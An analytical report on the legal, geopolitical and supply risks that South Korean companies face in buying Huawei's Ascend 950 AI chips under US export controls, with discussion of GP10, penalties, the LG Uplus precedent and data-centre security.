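BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern American exports of commercial goods that could also have military uses. The part of the EAR that matters most to a Korean buyer is General Prohibition 10 (GP10). It forbids anyone to deal in an item covered by the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the rules, or is about to break them, in connection with that item. GP10 is a little like a law against handling stolen goods, because a buyer who had no part in the original violation can commit a new one by acquiring the item while knowing about the first.

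The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its 13 May 2025 warning about Ascend chips on this prohibition. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues that American rules probably cover fast AI chips designed by Chinese companies, so designing and producing them required a US licence, and that production without one probably involved a violation. It says that companies now know this and risk punishment if they buy or use the chips without permission from BIS.

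BIS listed three chips that it presumes are subject to GP10, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It said that the list was not exhaustive and that it would make updates as needed. BIS does not appear to have added the 950 since.

BIS first said in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days, it replaced this with a sentence about alerting industry to the risks of using Chinese chips. This warning is closer to what BIS can support than the original legal conclusion, but BIS still addresses the guidance to companies both in the United States and abroad. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* also interprets the guidance as binding non-US companies. A Korean company therefore gains very little from the edit. Beijing has also threatened companies that comply with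 the guidance.

### The 950 is fast enough to count

The guidance applies to chips covered by 3A090, the category for advanced computing chips on the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current thresholds in October 2023. They depend mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by bit length. This is the score Nvidia kept low when it designed the H20. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is in the category whatever its size.

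The 950PR scores 8,000 at its announced FP8 speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second. The chip on the Atlas 350 card is slower, and its highest score comes from FP16.

| Chip | Speed × bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 |
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 425 × 16 | 6,800 |
| Ascend 950PR, as announced in 2025 | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 × 16 | about 12,500 |
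| Nvidia H200 | 990 × 16 | 15,840 |

Even the slower product is 42% above the threshold. The 950DT in Huawei's eight-chip server has the same arithmetic speed and so the same score. Huawei could not halve the score by counting the processor's two pieces of silicon separately, because the formula adds up all the processing units in a chip.

Huawei could in theory sell a slower version in South Korea, much as Nvidia made the H20 for China. A score just under 4,800 would still be too high, because 3A090 also covers nearly all data-centre chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800. Huawei would have to cut the chip's speed by about two-thirds, to roughly the level of the H20, and would lose the arithmetic advantage its sales pitch is based on.

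Washington objects to how Huawei is thought to have made the 950PR, not to the amount of computing power it provides. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and gave the H200 as an example. The United States may therefore license a chip with more than twice the 950PR's score for sale in China itself.

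### How American rules can cover a chip made in China

A chip shipped from a Chinese factory to a Korean data centre never enters the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made product if its maker produced it directly from certain American software or technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The rule also has conditions about where the product is going or who is involved in the deal.

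If Huawei laid out a chip with design software from Synopsys, an American company, and a Chinese factory etched it with machines from Lam Research in California, either the software or the machines could be enough to bring the chip under the EAR. Almost every advanced chip factory, including those in China, has some American equipment.

BIS thinks that someone probably needed a licence when the designer of such a chip sent the design files to the factory, and again when the factory sent the finished chips back. A licence may also have been necessary simply because of who took part. Since 2019, Huawei has been on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Its entry carries a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made items in transactions that involve Huawei.

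The evidence is stronger for Huawei's older chips than for the 950. In 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC in an Ascend 910B. TSMC could not lawfully have made that silicon for Huawei without a licence. Chinese factories reportedly make the 950, so unless BIS has unpublished evidence, it would have to rely more on inference about the tools those factories use.

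Huawei could claim that it designed and made the 950 without American tools. It has helped develop Chinese design software, and Chinese suppliers are making more of the machines that chip factories need. But making advanced chips without any American technology would be a remarkable achievement, and Huawei would have every reason to advertise it. A Korean bank could not easily check the claim, since it has no right to inspect a Chinese chip factory.

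The legal problem is how Huawei made the 950, not that the buyer is in South Korea. The United States doesn't generally require a licence to send 3A090 chips to Korean companies, which is why they can buy Nvidia's B200. If BIS considered the 950 lawfully made, a Korean company could buy it too.

Huawei Korea may be a difficulty, however, because its parent is Chinese. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to a company with a Chinese parent, even if that company is located outside China. If the 950 falls under the EAR, Huawei would seem to need a licence to ship the chip to its own subsidiary in Seoul. Shipping it without one would be a further violation, on top of any in its production. Shipping directly from China to the customer would avoid this further violation, but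 not any in production.

### Whether a public warning counts as knowledge

GP10 only applies to someone who knows about a violation. Lichtenbaum (2025), a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who formerly ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the EAR defines knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that a violation exists. BIS used almost the same words in its guidance, saying there was a "high probability" that making the chips required a licence. Lichtenbaum concludes that BIS has in effect ensured that the knowledge requirement is met. A company that deals in the chips and cannot show that BIS authorised their production may therefore be liable.

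BIS had done something similar with aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States required permission for aircraft under its rules to fly to Russia or Belarus, and BIS published a list of aircraft that appeared to have flown there without permission. The list eventually included hundreds. Anyone who then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the apparent violation. Before that, according to Lichtenbaum, BIS had typically used GP10 when a company reported its own violation and then had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission.

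The evidence of a violation is weaker for chips than for aircraft, and weaker still for the 950. BIS identified each aircraft and could point to a particular flight that others could verify. With the chips, it infers a violation from how the Chinese chip industry generally works. GP10 also refers to knowledge that a violation "has occurred", and a Korean company could argue that nobody can know of something that never happened. On that argument, BIS would have to prove that Huawei or its factory actually broke the rules, not just publish a statement that they probably did.

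That argument might succeed in court, but a buyer would take a risk by relying on it. The buyer would need to be right about what happened inside Chinese companies, and BIS may have intelligence that the buyer lacks.

The BIS guidance doesn't name the Ascend 950, but that is not much of a defence. BIS applied its "high probability" reasoning to every Chinese chip that meets 3A090, and named three chips only as examples. The omission might help a small company that had never heard of the guidance, but it would do little for a Huawei distributor or a large internet company with export-control lawyers.

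BIS recommends that before doing anything with a chip, a buyer ask the supplier to confirm that both the transfer of production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the chip from the factory to the designer or seller were authorised. Huawei probably has neither authorisation, because BIS generally does not grant such licences for Chinese AI development. A Korean buyer who asked and got no satisfactory reply would be in a worse position than before. Deliberately not asking would not help, since the EAR also allow BIS to infer knowledge from wilful avoidance of the facts.

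### What companies in South Korea would have to avoid

GP10 covers far more than buying. The table shows how it would apply to the companies normally involved in a sale in South Korea.

| Company | What it would do | Acts that GP10 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Order systems, keep stock and sell to customers | Order, buy, store, sell |
| Freight company | Deliver the servers | Transport, forward |
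| Bank or leasing company | Pay for the system and recover the money over time | Finance |
| Customer | Own the chips and run models on them | Buy, store, use |
| Maintenance company | Repair the servers | Service |

A related section of the EAR forbids negotiating to facilitate any of these acts, as Lichtenbaum mentions in a footnote. The Korean distributors had reportedly signed contracts and were working out prices by July 2026, so if BIS is right about the chips, the distributors may have taken on some legal risk before selling any.

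The prohibition also limits what a company can do with chips it already owns. It covers storing and disposing of them, so a customer who became worried about the law could not switch the system off and put it in a warehouse, or sell it, without first getting permission from BIS.

Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials have gone further in conversations with industry groups, where they said that most activities connected with a Chinese 3A090 chip raise a GP10 issue. Lichtenbaum's first example is a company that supplies a part, knowing that someone else will build it into a server with such a chip. The second is a company that updates software running on such a server, if the software supports the use of the chip. The officials would count the update as servicing the chip.

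Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this position unclear. GP10 forbids certain acts involving the item connected with a violation, which in these cases is the Chinese chip. A company that sells a memory module to a server builder is arguably not using or servicing the chip, which it may never see. Lichtenbaum urges BIS to set out its interpretation and legal reasoning in an official document, so that companies are not relying on what officials said in meetings.

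This is a good objection, and it matters in South Korea, which makes much of the world's memory and storage. Under the broad reading, a Korean manufacturer might have to find out whether its drives were going into Ascend servers. Under Lichtenbaum's narrower reading, it could sell the drives without violating GP10, although selling them to Huawei itself could still require a licence because of the Entity List. But the objection doesn't help a company that buys Ascend chips and runs its own models on them, because the regulation's text names both buying and using.

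The software example is harder to settle. A general security update for a database seems to have little to do with the chip. Rewriting a model's code so that it runs faster on Ascend is much closer to servicing the chip, and most Korean customers would need someone to do this.

### Testing a chip before buying

The guidance contains one exemption. BIS will not take action against a company that obtains a Chinese 3A090 chip only for technical analysis or evaluation of what an individual chip can do. It gives the example of destructive testing, in which engineers take a chip apart. Timing the memory of a single 950PR, as SemiAnalysis did, also seems to be the kind of work BIS meant to exempt.

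A Korean company could probably rely on the exemption if it obtained one Atlas 350 card and measured how fast it ran a standard model in a laboratory. Most trials that would help a buyer decide go further:

- **Linked chips.** A test of 64 or 96 chips measures the network and the software as well as the chips, and BIS refers to the capabilities of an individual chip.
- **Live service.** A bank that let the card answer customers' questions for a month would learn a lot about it, but it would also be using the chip for business. It would no longer have obtained the chip solely for evaluation.
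- **Keeping the hardware.** A trial that turns into a purchase would lose the exemption when the company decided to keep the chip in use.

The exemption applies to the party that obtains the chip. BIS did not say whether it also protects the distributor that lends or sells the chip for the test, though the exemption would have little value if nobody could safely supply one. The exemption is a promise not to enforce the rules, not a licence. A careful company would write down the purpose of the test in advance, limit it to one chip and plan what to do with the chip afterwards.

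This creates a practical problem for Huawei, because its case depends on how its chips perform in linked systems, and testing a single chip, the legally safest option, would show them at their worst.

### What the rule of November 2026 changed

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a large new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which is mainly about Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries. BIS does not mention GP10 or Ascend in its summary of the changes, and nothing in that summary withdraws the 2025 guidance.

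The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. But it keeps the Diffusion Rule's extension of the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the most important point for a buyer of Ascend chips. Without the worldwide scope, a Korean company would have had a better argument that a chip on its way from China to South Korea was outside US jurisdiction, though it would still have had to deal with the separate provision for transactions that involve Huawei.

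The main new restriction requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, calculated in the same way as for a single chip. About 760 Nvidia H200s or about 330 B200s would reach it. Data centres that already provided this much before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

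This limit would affect a Korean data-centre operator that rents out Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but not a Korean company that runs models for Korean customers. It might also apply to Ascend chips. If BIS is right that the EAR cover them, a SuperPoD with 1,024 of the slower 950DTs would score about 7 million, so a data centre that made two such SuperPoDs available to Chinese customers would exceed the limit.

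The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers may divert chips through them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. South Korea is not on the list, so Korean companies' access to Nvidia chips is unchanged. But the Secretary of Commerce can add countries, and BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the new rule. Using Ascend chips would not in itself evade the rule, which is about American chips.

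BIS also made it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that advanced chips from certain foreign designers are not restricted. This mostly affects designers that want to use factories outside China. Huawei already has trouble using them, and the change is unlikely to help.

BIS can change its position quickly. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR. The November rule narrows that position considerably. The earlier opinions would have somewhat helped a Korean company that rented Ascend capacity through Huawei Cloud, but BIS has never publicly explained how they fit with GP10's ban on "use". A company planning to keep a system for five years should expect the rules to change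 in that time.

### Penalties, and how likely they are

A company that violates the EAR can face a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods covered by the EAR and bars others from supplying those goods to it.

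The maximum fine could easily exceed the money a customer saves. In the five-year example above, a company that mostly generated text bought 136 Ascend chips for about 2.6 billion won and saved about 1.1 billion won compared with Nvidia. A fine of twice the purchase price would be 5.1 billion won. About a one-in-five chance of that fine would cancel the saving, before counting lawyers' fees or any loss of American supplies.

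The harm from a denial order would depend on how much a company relies on American suppliers. It would be disastrous for Samsung or SK hynix, which make chips with American equipment. A Korean hospital exports nothing, but an order could still hurt it because it probably uses American software and may want to buy Nvidia chips later. Small companies with few American suppliers have the least to lose, but they are also the least able to convert their software for Ascend.

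Distributors face more risk than most of their customers because BIS could treat each sale as a separate violation, while a customer buys only once. A distributor that also sells American software or security products could lose that business. It could ask Huawei to promise compensation, but that would not restore its access to American goods.

BIS has punished companies for supplying Huawei. *The U.S. Trade Sanctions Are Harming Everyone Else Except Huawei* (Sohail, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million. Two Bosch subsidiaries outside the United States had sold Huawei $70 million worth of sensors and software for phones without a licence, in about 100 transactions between 2020 and 2024. Bosch said the violations were unintentional. In 2023 the American hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over drives it had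 sold to Huawei, in a case BIS brought under the foreign direct product rule.

Both companies were selling to Huawei, so their position differed from a Korean buyer's. But the cases show that BIS will pursue the foreign subsidiaries of a large company from an allied country, and that an honest mistake is not a complete defence. Bosch paid a fine of about half the value of its sales to Huawei. A fine in the same proportion would cost the company in the example about 1.3 billion won, more than it saved.

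An aircraft case is closer in one respect, because the buyer lost what it had bought. Emtrasur, a Venezuelan cargo airline, acquired an American-made Boeing 747 from Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under US sanctions. In 2022 an American court issued a warrant to seize the plane on the ground that the transfer had violated export controls. Argentina, where it had landed, handed it over in 2024. But that violation was much easier to prove than one inside a Chinese chip factory would be, because the plane came from the United States and the seller was already barred from dealing in such goods.

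There may be few cases about Ascend chips, because so many companies in China use them that BIS could not realistically pursue them all. Lichtenbaum also describes the aim of the guidance as deterrence, which works without any prosecutions if companies stay away from the chips. But BIS would have more reason to pursue the first large Ascend installation in South Korea than another one in China, because the owner would probably have American suppliers and every other potential buyer in the country would notice a penalty. Punishment seems unlikely for a single card in a university laboratory, but for a publicly announced SuperPoD at a large exporter, the risk is probably high enough to stop the purchase.

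If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a Korean company on the Entity List, a September 2025 rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any business in which that company owned at least half. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which also states that US law lets BIS make such changes without advance notice or public comment.

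A Korean company could ask BIS for a written opinion or for permission before signing a contract. Permission would remove most of the legal risk, but BIS has little reason to grant it, since it issued the guidance to discourage this kind of purchase. A refusal would be written proof that the company knew BIS's view.

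## South Korea's position between the United States and China

South Korea relies on the United States for its defence and for permission to equip its chip factories in China, and it sends nearly a fifth of its exports to China. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly used this leverage to influence Korean sales of the Ascend 950. In the closest precedent, Washington spent years pressing for Huawei's removal from LG Uplus's mobile network. Korean ministers left the decision to the company, which kept the equipment but gave some new work to other suppliers. No Korean ministry or security agency appears to have taken a public position on Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

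### What Washington can do

The United States has been bound by treaty to defend South Korea since the 1950s and keeps about 28,500 troops there. In November 2025 it agreed to support Seoul's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and Korea needs American help to get fuel for them. Washington is very unlikely to put any of this at risk over a computer purchase. It could more plausibly share less information with Korean organisations that use Huawei systems. Since 2021, US law has also required the Pentagon to consider the risks of untrusted 5G equipment before it bases large units or major weapons in a country, but that law concerns the mobile networks American troops would use, not AI chips.

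Trade gives Washington a more flexible form of pressure. Under a deal set out in November 2025, the United States cut its tariff on Korean cars from 25% to 15%, and South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. Two months later President Trump threatened to restore the higher tariff because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. 박, 권 and 황 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 알래스카 LNG부터 '호남 반도체'까지…與野 충돌[종합]*, reported that in October 2026 legislators were still questioning the other $200 billion, especially a gas project in Alaska. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, replied that the project would have to make commercial sense.

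A Huawei sale would be tiny by comparison. The rumoured order of 2,000 Ascend chips would cost about 38 billion won at the price assumed in the five-year example above, while $200 billion is roughly 290 trillion won. The Korean government therefore has little economic reason to defend such a sale if Washington objects.

Samsung and SK hynix are more exposed. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These factories need American equipment, whose export to China the United States has restricted since October 2022. From 2023 both companies had standing permission to bring it in. The US Bureau of Industry and Security ended that permission on 31 December 2025 and replaced it with approvals for 2026 only. Officials can delay a yearly approval without announcing it, which is harder for an ally to protest than the public withdrawal of a standing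 permission.

Congress may add to the pressure through the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 that could push South Korea to restrict its own exports of chipmaking equipment to China. *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (Nam, 2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, which still needed a Senate vote and agreement between the two chambers. The draft exempts some equipment for existing foreign-owned plants, and Korean chipmakers would want to keep that exemption.

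South Korea has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Seoul signed the group's declaration on 12 December 2025, two weeks before Huawei announced its Korean plan. The signatories say they will reduce risky dependence on particular suppliers and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from control by countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding and does not bar members from buying Chinese accelerators, but American diplomats could cite it to Seoul if a large Korean data centre installed a SuperPoD.

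Washington can also offer South Korea rewards, as the country is not among the five for which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips. Lee (2026) argues in *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* that the new restrictions could strengthen Korea's position as a regional computing hub, although the country is short of electricity and Korean companies have investments in the affected countries. South Korea would lose that advantage if the Commerce Department added it to the list.

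### What Beijing can do

China is still South Korea's largest export market, but South Korea depends on it less than it did during the dispute over 5G. China bought about 18% of South Korea's exports in 2025, slightly more than the United States did. China's share was nearly a quarter in the first four months of 2019, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2019).

Beijing has shown it will use this dependence. After South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, China discouraged its citizens from visiting. *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma*, published by the American think tank CSIS, puts the lost tourism revenue at $5.1 billion. It also reports an allegation that a Chinese government agency warned Samsung and SK hynix not to block trade with Huawei. You Young-min, a former Korean science minister, argued that Huawei's 5G security should not even be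 discussed "because China is sensitive to it".

On 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS published its guidance on Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who "implements or assists in the implementation" of the American measures may be breaking China's anti-foreign-sanctions law. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* notes that the law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions. The government can freeze a company's assets in China and bar Chinese organisations from dealing with it, and Chinese companies can sue for their losses.

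In October 2025, Beijing used the law to sanction five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US government investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions for a year the following month, after a truce with Washington. Targeting American subsidiaries probably limited the damage to Hanwha's main business, but the sanctions showed that a company from a third country could face consequences for helping with an American measure.

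The threat would be hard to enforce against a company that doesn't buy Ascend chips. A Korean bank that finds them too slow or too expensive is making a commercial choice, not carrying out an American measure. A distributor that cancels a signed contract and cites the BIS guidance is in much more danger. The obvious defence is for a company to give a commercial reason for its decision, or no reason.

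The threats from the two governments are unequal. A Korean company can usually avoid trouble with both by quietly not buying, but keeping a purchase quiet would not make it lawful in BIS's view. Few companies may therefore publicly cite American pressure when they refuse, even if the pressure is working.

### Huawei in LG Uplus's network

LG Uplus, the smallest of South Korea's three mobile carriers, chose Huawei for its LTE network in October 2013. Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, cited a report that the US vice president raised the deal with South Korea's prime minister that December. White House security staff also asked the intelligence agencies to study the deal. SecurityWeek reported that two senior senators, Dianne Feinstein and Robert Menendez, wrote to the Obama administration that the integrity of telecoms equipment was critical to the US-South Korea alliance. A source quoted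 by Mobile World Live called the contract "basically a trade and business deal".

As a compromise, Seoul decided in February 2014 to route sensitive government data away from networks run on Huawei equipment, and American bases in Korea would not use the equipment, according to OODA Loop's *US fears of Chinese spying pressure South Korea into rerouting data* (2014). LG Uplus went ahead with its LTE network.

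The dispute returned with 5G. In May 2019 the newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that a State Department official had told a Korean counterpart that LG Uplus should "not be allowed to serve in sensitive areas in South Korea", and that Huawei should eventually leave the country. LG Uplus told Reuters that neither government had asked it for anything, but its shares fell 6% that morning. The following month a presidential official argued that the 5G network was "clearly separated" from military and security networks, according to Aju Daily's *Presidential official plays down security concerns about Huawei equipment*.

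South Korean carriers changed some of their plans. The Investor, a Korean business site, reports that after the American campaign against Huawei intensified, KT and LG Uplus both left the company out of new backbone networks, the high-capacity lines that connect the rest of the system.

In July 2020 Robert Strayer, a State Department official, publicly urged LG Uplus to move to "trusted vendors". Kim (2020) reported in *US takes on LG to hit Huawei* that Strayer thought a switch would cost less than 10% of the company's operating budget, and that the United States offered no money towards it. LG Uplus had operating costs of nearly 12 trillion won in 2019, so the cost could have approached 1.2 trillion won, about 1.7 times that year's operating profit.

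LG Uplus also had good commercial reasons to stay with Huawei. Huawei supplied about 30% of its 5G equipment and charged about 30% less than competitors for similar quality, Joselgina reported in *'Keep or Drop?' LG Uplus Caught in Huawei Dilemma*. LG Uplus told Strayer in reply that the equipment had proved secure, according to DT Next. A week after Strayer's appeal, Choi Ki-young, then science minister, told the National Assembly that the company would decide for itself, Cho reported in *Minister of Science and ICT*.

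That October, the State Department warned Korean companies of "potential legal risks" in dealing with Huawei and urged Seoul to join its Clean Network, a group of countries that kept Chinese suppliers out of 5G. Lim reports in *US Pressure on South Korea to Exclude Huawei* that the Korean government again called this a matter for private companies. In November, LG Uplus's finance chief said its Huawei coverage was complete and it had secured a stock of maintenance parts, according to Asia Economy's *LGU+ "No Issues with Huawei... 2G Service to Be Discontinued Next Year"*.

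The United States does not appear to have penalised LG Uplus, and Huawei says it is still a main supplier of 5G base stations in Seoul. But Huawei has not built much on that position. Financial News' *U.S. expands sweeping controls to Huawei subsidiaries* (2026) estimates that LG Uplus accounted for 86.1 billion won of Huawei Korea's sales in 2024, or 41% of the total. That was 15% less than the year before, and no other Korean customer is thought to have accounted for 10% or more.

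The precedent suggests that Seoul can decline to ban Huawei equipment without causing a crisis in the alliance, but it is less useful to Huawei in finding its first Ascend customer. LG Uplus already had Huawei LTE equipment, which worked most easily with Huawei's 5G equipment and would have been expensive to replace. A company that has never owned an Ascend chip can avoid the dispute by buying something else. The State Department's warnings about legal risk were also vague, whereas BIS has published guidance under which the buyer itself may be breaking the rules.

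### How an AI data centre differs from a mobile network

Mobile networks and AI data centres both run on complicated equipment that their owners cannot fully inspect and that needs regular updates and repairs. A malicious supplier could try to steal data or cause a failure through either kind of system. The two differ mainly in how well the owner can cut the equipment off from the outside world.

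Governments that wanted to keep some Huawei equipment hoped to limit it to the edge of the network (the antennas and base stations) and keep it out of the core, which manages calls and customer data. An analyst named Donahue argues that this distinction largely disappears in 5G and that a weakness at the edge could expose the core, according to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

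A hospital that used Ascend servers to summarise patients' notes could keep the servers in one locked room, block every connection to the internet and let staff reach them only over its internal network. Hidden code might still collect records or stop the servers on a certain date, but it would have no easy way to send the records out. An internet company with a public chatbot cannot isolate its servers completely, but it can put another manufacturer's firewall in front of them and allow only the traffic it expects. If it buys the complete package that Huawei prefers to sell, though, it would rely on Huawei's own network equipment to filter that traffic.

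The data in an AI system may also be more revealing than the data on a mobile network. Most internet traffic on a mobile network is encrypted, so someone who controlled a base station would learn more about where people were and when they were online than about what they wrote. An accelerator has to work on decrypted data, so a compromised server at a law firm could expose whole contracts, lawyers' questions about them, and the firm's own model.

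#### Remote maintenance

If Huawei Korea services its AI systems itself, its engineers might have regular access to customers' machines. Its distributors could do some of this work with local staff, and SK Shieldus's background in security may reassure customers. Huawei would probably still handle difficult faults.

Such faults could occur perhaps once every two days on a 1,024-chip SuperPoD. A customer could open a remote connection for each repair, watch and record what the engineer did, and then close the connection. It could instead require engineers to come to the site, but stoppages would last longer. Carriers face the same choice, but they cannot take a city's mobile network offline while they wait for an engineer.

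#### Software updates

An isolated system is safer only if its owner also controls the updates, because an engineer could unknowingly bring in a harmful update on a storage device. Huawei has promised to open the source code of CANN, which would let outsiders look for hidden functions. Customers would still have to check that the program they install matches the published code, and they would have to trust the firmware, the low-level software stored in the chips and circuit boards.

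Refusing updates is not a good long-term solution because the customer would miss security fixes and might be unable to run new models. Testing each update on a separate machine first would be better, though this is much easier for a bank with 20 servers than for a carrier with equipment all over the country. Testing may still miss code designed to stay inactive until later.

American sanctions can make the equipment they target riskier to use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in 2020 that new US restrictions on Huawei had increased the risk to British networks. If a supplier has to replace components quickly, outsiders have less time to study the new ones, and spare parts for the old ones may run out. Ascend customers could face similar problems, since Huawei keeps changing how it makes its chips and memory in response to export controls.

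#### Where the data is

A Korean company that owns its Ascend servers and keeps them in Korea can keep its data in the country. If it rents Ascend chips through Huawei's cloud, Huawei runs the machines, possibly in another country. Keeping the data isolated would then depend on Huawei's controls and on how Huawei responded to demands from Chinese intelligence services. For sensitive data, renting from Huawei is therefore much riskier than owning the same chips.

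In February 2025 South Korea blocked access to the Chinese AI service DeepSeek on official devices (Lim, 2025, *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*), but the block is poor evidence of what the government thinks about Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to servers in China. A ministry that ran the published DeepSeek model on its own servers would not send that data to China, whether the servers contained Nvidia or Ascend chips.

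Huawei AI servers in a data centre would in most respects pose less risk to American forces than Huawei equipment in a mobile network. Soldiers and their families use Korean mobile networks, and their calls would not pass through a bank's AI servers. Washington would have a stronger security argument against a sale if the buyer were a defence contractor or a cloud company with government customers.

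### What officials have said about Huawei's AI chips

No Korean ministry, legislator or security agency appears to have commented publicly in 2026 on Huawei's AI chips in South Korea, and no US official seems to have commented on the Korean plan. This silence is not evidence of approval or of a hidden ban. In 2020, ministers left LG Uplus's decision to the company, but they belonged to an earlier government and were talking about telecoms equipment rather than AI chips.

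In October 2025, Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition legislator, urged the science ministry to consider phasing out Huawei's network equipment, citing restrictions in other countries. A year later, a dispute broke out when it emerged that about 16% of the army's video-conferencing equipment came from a Chinese manufacturer, according to *‘China phobia’ spreads from Huawei to the military* (Kim, 2026). Any ministry considering an Ascend system could expect similar questions.

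That same month, the National Assembly's science committee questioned the ministry about AI data centres. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[종합] PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지⋯과방위, ICT 현안 집중 점검*, report a debate about tax breaks and power rules. The government wants 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029. The debate they describe was about how to get the centres built rather than which country's chips to use in them.

In August 2026, South Korea's AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that American export controls on the most advanced AI models could return at any time, as they had in June for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Huawei could use Ha's worry about depending on the United States to argue for a second supplier of chips. But Ha's answer was for South Korea to keep building its own AI.

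On 5 March, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a US House committee on China asked the administration to extend its restrictions on Huawei to Futurewei, the company's American research subsidiary. Financial News expected the campaign to tighten restrictions to make it harder for Huawei Korea to win new business customers, but the request did not address Korean buyers.

Malaysia may be the first test of how Washington treats a friendly country that openly chooses Ascend. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that, as of September, no government had publicly defied the BIS guidance and Malaysia had signed nothing. The United States gave smuggling as the reason for its November licence requirement, so the requirement may not be a response to Malaysia's interest in Huawei. Korean companies would learn more from Washington's response to a signed Malaysian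 contract, although a government's purchase for a national project is more political than a private company's order for a few servers.

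## Whether Huawei can supply customers abroad

Huawei makes enough Ascend chips to fill a small South Korean order, but it cannot meet demand in China. In September 2026 it reportedly shelved its plans to sell the chips worldwide because of this shortage. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production of the 950DT, the chip in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, more than anything else. Huawei had tried to compete with Nvidia in other foreign markets before South Korea, but no contract for Ascend 950 hardware outside China is publicly known.

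### From silicon to finished chip

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the Ascend 950's processors using a method called N+3, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*. US export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. As a result, SMIC fits half as many transistors into each square millimetre as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia's Rubin chips, Epoch AI estimates.

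Huawei responded by using smaller pieces of silicon. The older 910C has two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. A single defect can ruin a piece, so larger ones fail more often. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, about 35% of the 950's pieces would work, compared with 18% of the 910C's.

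At that rate, each wafer (a silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips) would yield about 25 Ascend 950 processors, and making a million processors a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older SemiAnalysis forecast, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and predicted that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck. SMIC has other customers and its real yields may be worse, but the forecast capacity is about 18 times what those processors would require.

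The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does this for Nvidia, but US sanctions bar Huawei from TSMC's packaging lines, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* points out. China has large packaging companies of its own. Packaging failures are expensive because they waste working processors and memory. Epoch AI assumes in one calculation that a fifth of packages fail.

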